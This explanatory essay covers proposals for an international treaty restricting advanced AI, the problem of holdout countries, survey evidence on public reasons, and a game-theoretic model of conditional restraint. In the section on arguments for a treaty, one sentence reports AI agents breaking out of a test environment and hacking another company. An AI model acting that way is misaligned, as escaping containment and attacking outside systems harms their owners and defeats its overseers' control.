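# Public arguments for and against an international treaty restricting advanced AI, and the problem of countries that refuse to join

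## What is being proposed, and why one country's refusal matters

An international treaty restricting advanced AI would bind the states that joined it to limit development of the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their planned successors. No such treaty exists. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking member states to begin discussing a common framework for managing the risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Campaigners and some researchers want governments to go further and halt part of the work. Many people who sympathise with them think restraint makes sense only if every country takes part. They fear that a holdout, a country that refuses to join, would keep building after the others had stopped.

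### What a treaty would limit

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of processing power, known as compute, which developers get from specialised chips in data centres. The total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), gives a rough guide to how capable the finished model will be, and an inspector could in principle measure it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets its limits in FLOP. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. The draft agreement would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese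 model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24, so the ceiling is well below what developers had already used. People could keep using existing models.

A ceiling on compute would not limit AI capability for long by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and the draft requires no approval below 10^22. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make frontier systems more capable, with exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The drafters concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

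Other proposals specify the outcome to be prevented. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) calls on governments to prohibit superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for such a ban. A ban on superintelligence is easier to explain to voters than a limit on computing operations, but harder to apply. Nobody can inspect a system before it exists, and developers cannot reliably predict when a model in training will acquire a dangerous ability. A workable ban would need a measurable proxy, probably compute.

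(The word has lately acquired a second meaning. A US executive order of 29 September 2026 directs the federal government to write "Super Intelligence" for artificial intelligence wherever the law allows, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. An American official document with the term in its title may therefore concern AI of any kind.)

All these limits apply to building AI, and agreements about using it are separate. For example, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Both countries could keep that agreement while training ever larger models.

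Countries and companies can also restrict AI without a treaty. A national law binds only the people and companies under that country's jurisdiction, and a company's pause binds only that company, for as long as it chooses. For example, Miotti recounts that in April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic's competitors remained free to release their own models, and withholding a finished model is a smaller step than not training the next one.

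In a voluntary accord, several parties make promises that no court will enforce. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the most prominent example, which President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee. Business Standard points out that the accord is not a law, and none of these four measures limits the size of a training run.

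With few exceptions, a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Each of those states must then make its own companies obey, usually through a national law. No institution can impose a treaty on China or the United States the way a parliament can impose a law on a company that objects, so a refusal worries people more with a treaty than with a domestic law.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

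The public argument took its present shape with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The letter, signed by more than 31,000 people, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to "include all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

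Within days, Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, raised the problem of holdouts. He said he did not understand who could stop, and asked "would every country in the world agree to stop", as Pringle (2023) reported in *‘It won’t solve the challenges’*. The Future of Life Institute had already answered this worry in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). It said the institute's call concerned only "a very small pool of actors" able to train such models, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

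That last claim looks weaker now than it did in 2023. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so a six-month American pause would use up the entire lead. The estimate does not refute the institute's proposal, which asked all the leading developers to stop together, but it does show how much the proposal depended on "all key actors" taking part.

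The laboratories did not pause. When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) pointed instead to a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. By then, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) had gathered signatures for a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Because the sentence proposed no particular measure, people who disagreed about what to do could easily sign it.

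On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. This goes much further than the institute's 2023 letter, which called for a pause of some months on the next generation of ordinary models. The new prohibition would cover a system that does not yet exist and has no set end date. The first signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. By 2026 the institute counted 134,015 signatures.

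The signatories interpret it differently. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but merely a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His comment appears in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a later reposting of the institute's press release. The wording allows both readings because it mentions no country, treaty or enforcing body. A person could sign it believing that the United States should stop tomorrow, or that nobody should stop until China does.

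### With others, without them, or not at all

Those two signatories would disagree about whether a country should limit its own AI development whatever the others do. The one who wants the United States to stop tomorrow thinks it should, a position known as unilateral restraint. Miotti comes close to this view. He wants the United States to build an international agreement, but also to prohibit superintelligence at home without waiting for one. He argues that it is in no country's interest for anyone, itself included, to build a system that could overpower its security forces. If he is right, a country has no reason to copy a reckless rival, though the rival remains a danger.

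The signatory who would wait for China gives conditional support, backing restraint only if other countries, or certain named rivals, restrain themselves too. Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz*, a German commentary from autumn 2026, argues that no company or country can stop alone, and that a pause would be possible and fair only if taking part were obligatory and verifiable for all. HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race* reports similar reasoning from some activists at a protest outside OpenAI's headquarters in November 2026. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, warned there that if the United States stopped alone, competitors such as China would take a dangerous lead. The protesters were asking for a treaty between those two countries, a much narrower condition than requiring every country to join.

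Other people want no restraint. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, while executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown. President Trump told a meeting of Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

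These positions are less distinct than their labels suggest. A yes-or-no question about a treaty doesn't separate people who reject it because they think the danger is small from those who think the danger is large but the treaty would fail. Good evidence that other countries would comply might change the second group's minds, but it would be irrelevant to the first group's objection.

### Free-riding and being left behind

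People who ask "what about the countries that refuse?" often have two different worries in mind. One is the free-rider problem. If restraint by some countries makes the whole world safer, a country that refuses shares in the safety without giving anything up, and if enough countries reason like this, too few restrain themselves. The other worry is about relative position, that a country which holds back will be left behind, losing power or wealth to one that does not. According to Berliner Zeitung, a company whose models fall behind loses customers, capital and staff to its competitors, and a country may lose its geopolitical dominance.

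Free riding and gaining a competitive advantage can each happen without the other. Suppose the households on a riverside street pay for a flood barrier and one household refuses. The barrier protects that house too, so its owner free-rides, but he doesn't overtake his neighbours in anything they compete over. Now suppose a runner gives up painkillers to save her knees while her rivals keep taking them. She drops in the rankings, but her rivals aren't free riding, because her restraint protects only her own knees.

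The same holds for AI. A country with no AI industry could stay out of a treaty and pay nothing towards inspections. If the treaty prevented a catastrophe, that country would be as safe as the members, and no member would have fallen behind it. Conversely, a government might restrict AI at home to protect its workers' jobs. Other countries would be no safer, but their companies might well pull ahead.

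The holdout that people fear is a country that has chips and engineers and intends to continue developing advanced AI. Whether it also free-rides on the treaty depends on the nature of the danger. If each additional project adds a little to the total risk, a lone developer benefits from other countries' restraint and also gains ground on them. Scher and colleagues take the starker view that anyone who builds superintelligence, anywhere, threatens everyone. On that view, a holdout that succeeds can't free-ride, because it destroys its own safety along with everyone else's. The countries that stopped have made sacrifices and lost their position, and they are still in danger.

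If one household refuses to pay for the street's barrier, the neighbours can cover its share and still build it. But treaty members cannot make up for a rival state that is training a dangerous system, however much they restrain themselves. The treaty therefore has to ensure that such a state either holds back or lacks the means to train one.

### Signing, complying, and which countries count

"Only if every country kept to it" also conflates joining a treaty with complying with it. A country joins by accepting the treaty's obligations, normally by signing and ratifying it, and complies by keeping those obligations afterwards. A government can join and then train a forbidden model in a hidden data centre. Another can stay outside and build no such model, because it lacks the chips or because its own law forbids it. A list of signatories is therefore a poor guide to which countries are refraining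 from building these models.

Scher and colleagues treat countries outside the agreement and secret state projects inside it as separate threats. Secret projects call for verification, which means using inspections, monitoring or technical devices to check that the parties are keeping to the terms. Verification does not stop a country that openly refuses to join, and for that case the draft relies on export controls and other pressure. A Chinese signature without verification would do little to reassure a conditional supporter who distrusts China. Scher and colleagues expect the distrust to be mutual, with each government assuming that the other is hiding chips.

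"Every country" is also ambiguous, because it could mean every member of the United Nations or only every country able to build leading AI models. Most of the UN's 193 member states could not train such a model. Guterres said in November 2026 that the capacity to weaponise AI lay with two countries and a limited number of companies, dpa-AFX reported. Requiring universal membership would let any of the 193 block an agreement, whereas requiring only the capable countries to join would, for now, involve far fewer.

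Scher and colleagues write that a halt "must extend to all countries", but their reasoning requires only that no country pursue dangerous development, which is possible without every country signing a treaty. They think a determined coalition led by the United States and China could bring other potential developers in, or else suppress their work enough that it posed no threat.

The list of countries that matter grows with the time the treaty has to last. By the same estimate, a pause by the United States alone would hold for about six months, and one by the United States and China together for perhaps a couple of years, before the next developer reached the same point. These are rough figures from people who advocate a halt, and they measure the time needed to catch up with the best models of 2025, not to reach superintelligence. Still, the direction seems right, because more countries will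 be able to build a given capability if the compute it requires keeps falling. Miotti fears that within a few years the requirements could fall so far that monitoring becomes impossible and even terrorist groups could meet them.

A country's membership can also matter because it supplies what others need to build advanced AI. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces nearly all of those chips, as Miotti notes. If the Netherlands refused to join, the danger would be ASML continuing to supply countries that wanted to build a superintelligence, not the Netherlands building one itself.

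## The reasons people give for and against a treaty

There seems to be no published study in which researchers asked a representative sample why they would support or oppose a treaty on advanced AI, and then sorted the answers. Some researchers have asked people to explain their views of AI risk in their own words, and others have asked people to judge ready-made arguments about related proposals, such as a ban on autonomous weapons. These studies show which reasons people recognise and find persuasive, but not how many people would accept a treaty only if every country complied, because the researchers didn't ask about that condition.

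### Reasons in people's own words

The most careful classification of objections is Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (2023). The researchers asked 1,101 US adults from an online panel whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, and why. They then coded the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. One answer could count under several themes. Of those who disagreed, 36% wrote that other problems mattered more, often climate change. About 23.4% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% thought it was not a threat yet. The belief that humans would stay in control and the benefits of AI each came up in 8.8% of answers.

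None of these themes concerned other countries, but that may only be because the sentence proposes no measure for a foreign rival to ignore. The sample was also unweighted, and the people who disagreed were young, with an average age of about 34. The objections still matter for a treaty, because even perfect compliance would not answer them. For example, someone who thinks that people can always switch an AI off would see no need for a treaty.

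*Americans on AI, in their own words* (Slingshot Strategies, 2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 US adults in March and April 2026. The largest group, 33%, were worried but had mixed feelings. They talked mostly about the lack of regulation, lost jobs and misinformation. A few said, unprompted, that even the people building AI don't seem to feel in control of it.

Competition with China came up in interviews that the Associated Press conducted alongside a poll in 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* quotes Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, who objected on moral grounds to developing AI because a rival is doing so. She thought Americans could be more humane than to say "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it". Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, expected AI to keep evolving and saw nothing he could do to control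 it, a view that doesn't depend on foreign competition. Two interviews can't show how common either attitude is.

The closest match to the "only if everyone complies" reasoning is in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen to a message, which shows researchers which sentences gain or lose their support. Engagious ran the tests in July and August 2026 with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women, then discussed the messages with them. Some of the conservative men feared that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would require China to restrain itself. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

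These men wanted a treaty that would make restraint bearable, but a pollster could easily mistake them for opponents of restraint if they said "China won't stop." The evidence is thin, though. "Some" men in a handful of focus groups may be very few people, and Engagious was looking for messages that would build support for AI safety rules, not for an unbiased picture of opinion.

A treaty may not come up when people choose their own agenda. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a panel of 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland who deliberated for four days in November 2025 at a technical university in Lausanne. The organisers chose them by weighted lottery from volunteers among the 734 people who had answered a survey. The panel grouped its 20 proposals under five issues: the role of the state, access and education, work, traceability of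 content, and responsible practices. None of these issues is about relations between countries. In the earlier survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. But only 7% wanted international organisations to have the main responsibility for governing AI, while 31% chose the Swiss government and 27% didn't know.

Switzerland trains none of the leading models, so its citizens had good reason to focus on what their own government could do. But the result suggests that people who fear uncontrollable AI may not propose a treaty unprompted.

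### Reasons people weigh when someone supplies them

The best evidence on how people weigh arguments about an AI-related treaty is *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. The programme gives respondents a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side before asking for a decision, and experts from both sides check the material. Its survey of 1,202 US adults in July and August 2025 covered a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control.

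Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing. One was that such weapons might reduce civilian casualties. Another concerned countries that refuse to join: by constraining itself and its allies, the United States could give an advantage to enemies who use the weapons. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments in favour convincing, including that the weapons are too likely to get out of control and that nobody will truly know the risks until armies deploy them. In the end, 74% wanted the United States to work towards a treaty with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% in 2024.

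At least 60% of respondents found each argument against the treaty convincing, and at least 74% found each argument for it convincing, so at least a third must have found arguments on both sides convincing. Many people therefore accepted that a holdout could gain an advantage, or that the weapons had their uses, and wanted the treaty anyway. The percentages don't show how many of this group accepted the point about holdouts in particular, but a clear majority of all respondents did, and it did not decide whether they supported the treaty.

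Support for a treaty on advanced AI could well be lower than support for a ban on autonomous weapons. Civilians would lose little from a weapons ban, whereas a limit on training would prevent AI systems that might also have been useful in medicine. The Maryland question also asked whether the United States should *work to create* a treaty, so someone who would accept limits only if China and Russia did too could readily answer yes. The respondents came from online opt-in panels with a response rate of 7.9%. Weighting can correct for the sample's mix of ages and parties, but not for whatever makes some people willing to read policy briefings.

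A survey for the Future of Life Institute asked about reasons more directly. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and reported the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", the survey's term for superintelligence, then rated a list of benefits as reasons to develop it and a list of risks as reasons not to.

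Solving major scientific challenges ranked first among the benefits, with 67% of respondents calling it a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Competing with other countries ranked third, at 59%. Among the risks, 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop it, and the same share said so of AI becoming impossible to control. All six risks scored between 61% and 66%, so their ranking means little. Respondents may have been expressing a general unease rather than judging each risk separately.

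Since 59% of respondents rated international competition a good reason to build superhuman AI and 66% rated extinction a good reason not to, at least a quarter must have done both. Among those who scored highest on a quiz about current AI capabilities, the figures were 65% and 79%, so the overlap was at least 44%. A treaty that bound rivals would address both concerns, so these people might well support one on that condition, though the survey didn't ask whether they would.

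The policy questions in the same survey didn't mention other countries. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, but respondents could have pictured a pause by American companies or by the whole world. The institute published these results three days before its call for a prohibition. Respondents also read that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or weeks, a claim that may have made the risks seem closer.

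### The arguments for a treaty

The simplest case for a treaty is that the danger crosses borders. A system that escaped its developer's control could act over the internet against people in countries that had no say in building it, and a national law would not protect them. The best reply is that most of what people worry about, such as job losses, harm to children and misuse of personal data, happens under some government's jurisdiction, and that government can act today without China's agreement. This shows that a treaty is the wrong tool for most AI harms, but it doesn't settle whether a treaty is the right one for loss of control.

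Miotti also argues that nobody wins a race to build a system that would overpower its makers. But this applies only to systems beyond human control, and no one knows at what point a system would become uncontrollable. Before that point, a lead in AI may be very valuable to an army or an economy. A government confident in its engineers will also assume that it can control systems that others can't. To persuade such a government, an advocate would have to show that its confidence is misplaced, and general warnings may not be enough. Engagious found that warnings from the heads of AI companies did little to persuade conservatives that catastrophe was plausible. An account of OpenAI's agents breaking out of a test environment and hacking the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 was much more persuasive.

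Advocates also point out that rival countries have limited dangerous technologies before. Americans seem to support such limits. In a national survey of 2,509 adults in February 2026, 79% favoured nuclear arms control treaties with Russia that include extensive inspections, and 78% favoured keeping to the international moratorium on nuclear tests, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026). The programme chose its questions because earlier surveys had found agreement between the parties on them, so the results don't represent opinion on foreign policy generally. Public support also doesn't show that the treaties worked.

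Sceptics answer that nuclear arms control required less of its parties. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals but kept enough warheads to deter each other, so neither had to rely on the other's honesty to survive. A country that stopped training advanced AI while a rival secretly continued might have no comparable deterrent. This difference weakens the nuclear analogy most for a treaty requiring a complete halt, and less for one that stops every party at roughly the same level and lets them resume if one cheats.

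### The arguments against

Opponents say rivals will refuse to join or will cheat, and experts give them some support. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about how countries would govern AI by 2035. They saw a bilateral agreement between the United States and China as the most likely route to binding rules, but CFR calls such an agreement "a dim prospect" given relations between the two countries. There is also a little evidence from China. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports a survey that asked students at leading Chinese universities about a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems. About 43% opposed it, 35% supported it and 21% were neutral or unsure.

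The proposed pause was worldwide, so unless the students assumed that other countries would cheat, many of them probably opposed it for reasons other than fear of a foreign holdout. Students don't make China's policy, and more than a third of them were in favour, so the result doesn't prove that China would refuse. The better reply to the argument is that a country's position can change. Governments sign when they expect to gain, and whether China would gain depends on what the United States offers and threatens, which can't be predicted before negotiations begin.

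A related objection is that nobody can check compliance, because software leaves no radioactive trace and a model is a file that someone can copy. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the most detailed proposal, think inspectors can still monitor the chips and data centres. By their own assessment, the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, though they concede that advances in AI methods could weaken it and that the political will doesn't exist. The objection sets too high a standard if it requires inspectors to catch every violation, because they only need to catch large ones early enough for the other parties to respond. New AI methods are a more serious problem, since checks that would work in 2026 may not work ten years later.

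Another argument against a treaty is that it would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop "expert-level" AI, meaning autonomous systems as good as skilled human experts at a wide range of tasks. That was a higher share than for any other reason on the survey's lists. Advocates reply that existing models and narrow medical tools could continue under a treaty such as Scher's, and that a pause only delays the other benefits. But patients who die during the delay would not benefit from a later cure. A defence of a treaty has to accept this harm and argue that the risk it avoids is larger, so the dispute again depends on how likely a catastrophe is.

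A related objection is that a country that stops will fall behind in wealth and influence. Burrows, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, replies that in most sectors, being able to use AI on a large scale matters far more than having the largest model. If so, a country could stop training bigger models and still gain ground by making better use of the ones it has. This reply is more convincing for hospitals and factories than for cyberattacks, where a slightly stronger model may be able to break into systems that a weaker one cannot.

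Finally, people object that a global authority would threaten national sovereignty. Engagious found that conservatives distrusted the idea of "more regulation" and the bureaucracy behind it, though they grudgingly accepted specific rules. One liberal woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" States do join treaties by consent, which is the usual reply, but an effective AI treaty might require foreign inspectors in American data centres, and powerful members would put pressure on countries that preferred to stay out.

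Americans don't seem to reject such intrusions on principle. Among Republicans, 81% favoured the nuclear treaties with inspections, and 75% favoured the autonomous weapons treaty with an international enforcement agency, close to the 77% of Democrats who did. In the Bryson Gillette survey, international scientific organisations were also among the most popular choices to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. But a scientific panel that gives advice has far less power than an agency that can shut down a data centre, and support for one may not carry over to the other. People may well find "a world authority over AI" alarming and "inspectors who count chips in both countries" reasonable, even if the two phrases describe much the same arrangement.

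### Four meanings of "only if every country complies"

People who set this condition in the same words may be making different claims, about effectiveness, security, fairness or trust. Evidence that satisfies someone making one of these claims will not persuade someone making another.

As a claim about effectiveness, the condition means that partial restraint achieves nothing. If five countries stop and a sixth builds the dangerous system, the five have suffered for nothing. This holds only if the sixth country can build the system and would do so just as soon without the others' help or example. If stopping the five delays the danger, or removes some of the projects that could go wrong, partial restraint has achieved something. Answering the worry would take evidence about which countries can train such systems and how much time a smaller group could gain.

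Others fear being overpowered. They might agree that American restraint would make the world somewhat safer and still reject it because it would leave the United States weaker than China. The number of countries that comply hardly matters to them, since one powerful rival outside the treaty is worse than a hundred small ones. They need assurance that the limits will bind the rival too, that they will have enough warning if it moves to break them, and that the United States may resume development if the rival does. Evidence that AI gives no decisive military advantage would also help.

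Economic fear of China can easily be mistaken for military fear. National Security Action's *Americans View China as an Economic Competitor* (2025) summarises six online focus groups with voters in ten US states, who talked about China as an economic competitor far more than as a geopolitical adversary. When voters like these worry about "falling behind China", they may be thinking of factory closures rather than war. Trade measures or a share in the profits of AI could address the economic fear, but would not reassure people worried about a military threat.

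The fairness version is that we should not bear the burden alone. Suppose a treaty worked perfectly, but one rich country stayed outside, built nothing dangerous and sold AI services to the customers whom members' companies had to turn away. Many people would resent that country even though it threatened nobody and did not undermine the treaty. More inspections would not help with this, but sharing the burden would, for example by compensating the countries that give up most or denying outsiders access to members' markets. A poorer country might also appeal to fairness against the countries asking for the treaty, arguing that those that have already built powerful models and grown rich on them should bear most of the burden.

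Distrust is a separate objection because it concerns the countries that do sign. Someone who expects China to cheat needs both verification and a credible plan for what happens when inspectors find a violation. A record of rivals keeping similar promises might help, although a determined sceptic will say that the rivals cheated and didn't get caught.

Two follow-up questions would separate these positions. The first is whether people would still object if the only country to refuse had no ability to build advanced AI. Those worried about effectiveness or security would have no reason to, but those worried about fairness might. The second is whether it would be enough for China to sign without inspections. Those who say no are worried about trust. The conservative men in the Engagious groups feared that nothing would hold China back, but they wanted a *binding* agreement, which would be of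 little use to someone convinced that China would break any promise. Their fear therefore looks more like a worry about security or fairness than settled distrust, though they may have assumed that "binding" included inspections.

No study so far has included such questions. The Maryland survey tested a security argument, and Bryson Gillette's phrase "competing with other countries" could mean security, money or prestige. The studies therefore don't show how many conditional supporters care mainly about fairness and how many think partial restraint is useless.

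### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

People can report what they think more reliably than why they think it. When asked for a reason, people often look for one that sounds sensible and fits the opinion they have already given. Rethink Priorities warned that its respondents' explanations might be rationalisations of this kind, and that people might keep objecting even if someone answered their stated objection. For example, someone who dislikes regulation may say "China won't comply" because it sounds more responsible than "I don't like being told what to do", and someone who dislikes technology companies may cite extinction for a similar reason.

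People asked about an unfamiliar subject may have no settled opinion to explain. In its 2023 survey on pausing AI research, Rethink Priorities worried about collecting "pseudo-opinions", answers people make up on the spot because they were asked. The Slingshot interviews show how much answers can depend on the wording. When the interviewers described Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its model for autonomous weapons, then asked about AI in war in general, most reactions were opposed. When they described the US military using AI to find more than 2,000 targets in Iran, the largest group approved. A treaty could similarly be popular in principle but less popular once a question describes what Americans would have to switch off.

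Some results suggest that the reasons people give don't always determine their decisions. In the first round of the Engagious tests, participants supported six policies, including incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Fear of catastrophe can't have been essential to that support, perhaps because the policies appeal for several reasons. Concern about American leadership may not decide views on treaties either. In June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center (2026) that it was important for the United States to lead in AI. If this concern decided views on treaties, one would expect a similar partisan gap over the autonomous weapons ban, but the Maryland survey found almost none. The comparison is rough, since the surveys are a year apart and concern different technologies.

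Pollsters also offer their own guesses about people's reasons. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China and that very few want to stop it completely, and presents the first opinion as partly explaining the second. That may be true, but finding both opinions in the same poll doesn't show that one caused the other. When voters had to choose in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing America's lead. At least some of the people who bring up China would apparently accept restrictions without a promise from China.

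A rationalisation can still be a good argument. If China would cheat, that is a problem for the treaty even when the person who raises it dislikes regulation for other reasons. Motives matter to anyone who hopes to change minds, because meeting a condition, such as China joining, wins over only the people whose support depended on it. To estimate how many people that is, researchers would have to offer some respondents a treaty that China has joined and others the same treaty without China, then compare how many in each group support it.

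## When restraint makes sense if others may refuse

People who say "we should stop only if they do" are claiming that one country's best choice depends on what another country chooses. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, offers a way to test that claim. A game consists of players, the options open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how good or bad each combination of choices would be for each player. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice, though the outcome can still be bad for all of them.

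### Two countries, four outcomes

In an example with invented numbers, two countries can each build advanced AI or hold back, and each would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if both hold back, 20% if only one builds and 30% if both build. A country that builds alone gains 10 from its lead, and the other loses 15.

If both countries hold back, each expects to lose 2% of 100, a payoff of −2. If both build, each gets −30. If only one builds, it expects to lose 20 to the danger but gains 10, for a payoff of −10. The other faces the same danger and loses another 15, for a payoff of −35.

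| One country's payoff | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | −2 | −35 |
| It builds | −10 | −30 |

If the other country holds back, restraint is the better choice, with a payoff of −2 rather than −10. If the other country builds, building is better, with a payoff of −30 rather than −35. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. Mutual restraint and mutual building are both equilibria, but both countries much prefer mutual restraint.

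The conditional supporter is right about this game, but a country can be "confident enough" without being nearly certain. If p is the probability that the other country holds back, restraint yields −2p − 35(1 − p) on average and building yields −10p − 30(1 − p). Restraint is better when p is above 5/13, about 38%. A country that thinks its rival will probably build can still do better by holding back, because restraint leaves it 8 better off if the rival holds back too and only 5 worse off if the rival builds.

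### What would change the answer

If the other country holds back, restraint cuts the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, a benefit worth 18, but gives up a gain of 10. If the other country builds, restraint cuts the chance by 10 points, a benefit worth 10, but brings a loss of 15. Changing any of these four numbers can change what kind of game the countries are playing.

If the lone builder's gain exceeds 18, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. With a gain of 20, for example, building alone yields 0 and mutual restraint still yields −2, so each country builds even if it is certain that the other won't, and both end up at −30. Assurances that the other side will comply are therefore useless. Someone who says "only if everyone complies" is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that their own country would comply.

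If instead the abstainer's loss is below 10, restraint is best whatever the other country does, so neither country has a selfish reason to wait for the other to abstain first. With a loss of 5, for example, a lone abstainer gets −25, which is better than the −30 it would get by joining the race.

Penalties on a holdout reduce its gain from building alone. Cutting that gain from 10 to 5 lowers the required confidence from 38% to 28%, and cutting it from 20 to 15 turns a prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game. Defences, such as networks that can withstand AI-run cyberattacks, reduce the loss to a country that abstains while others build. Cutting that loss from 15 to 12 lowers the required confidence from 38% to 20%.

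Verification mainly changes p, a country's estimate of what its rival is doing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also distinguish verification, which doesn't change the payoffs, from commitments, which do. They doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs enough when a state's survival is at stake. But verification can also change the payoffs if it gives early warning. A country that catches its rival cheating after a month and resumes its own work loses less than 15, and the rival gains less than 10.

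Of the four meanings of the condition, effectiveness corresponds to the 10 points of risk that a lone abstainer still removes, security to its loss of 15, and trust to p. The fourth, fairness, has no corresponding quantity unless someone counts resentment as a loss.

The two governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose one of them puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% if neither builds, 5% if one does and 8% if both do. It will then build whatever the other does, because building scores +5 rather than −2 if the other abstains, and −8 rather than −20 if the other builds. The other government still believes the higher figures, but it expects this and builds too. One sceptical government is therefore enough to start the race, even if the other is right about the risk.

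### What unanimity demands

The more countries a treaty depends on, the less likely it is that all of them will comply. If each country has a 95% chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all comply is about 86% for three countries, 60% for ten, and one in 20,000 for the 193 members of the United Nations. For a 95% chance that all ten comply, each would need a 99.5% chance of complying.

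Combining this with the 38% from the example gives a rough limit on the number of members. If a single builder does as much damage as the rival in the two-country game, a country could accept a treaty with at most 18 others who are each 95% reliable.

Multiplying each country's chance of complying assumes that governments decide independently, which is a weak assumption because they watch one another. If most comply because the rest do, they will tend to comply together or break the treaty together. Full compliance is then more likely than the multiplied figure, though a treaty that does fail may fail all at once. The chance that every country complies still generally falls as more countries are included, which is another reason to make restraint conditional only on the compliance of countries able to build dangerous models.

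### Treaties that have to enforce themselves

Environmental economists have worked on this problem since well before anyone proposed an AI treaty. Barrett (1999) lists tuna fishing, Black Sea pollution and ozone damage among the problems that resemble a prisoner's dilemma in their basic form. No outside authority can make states keep an agreement, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

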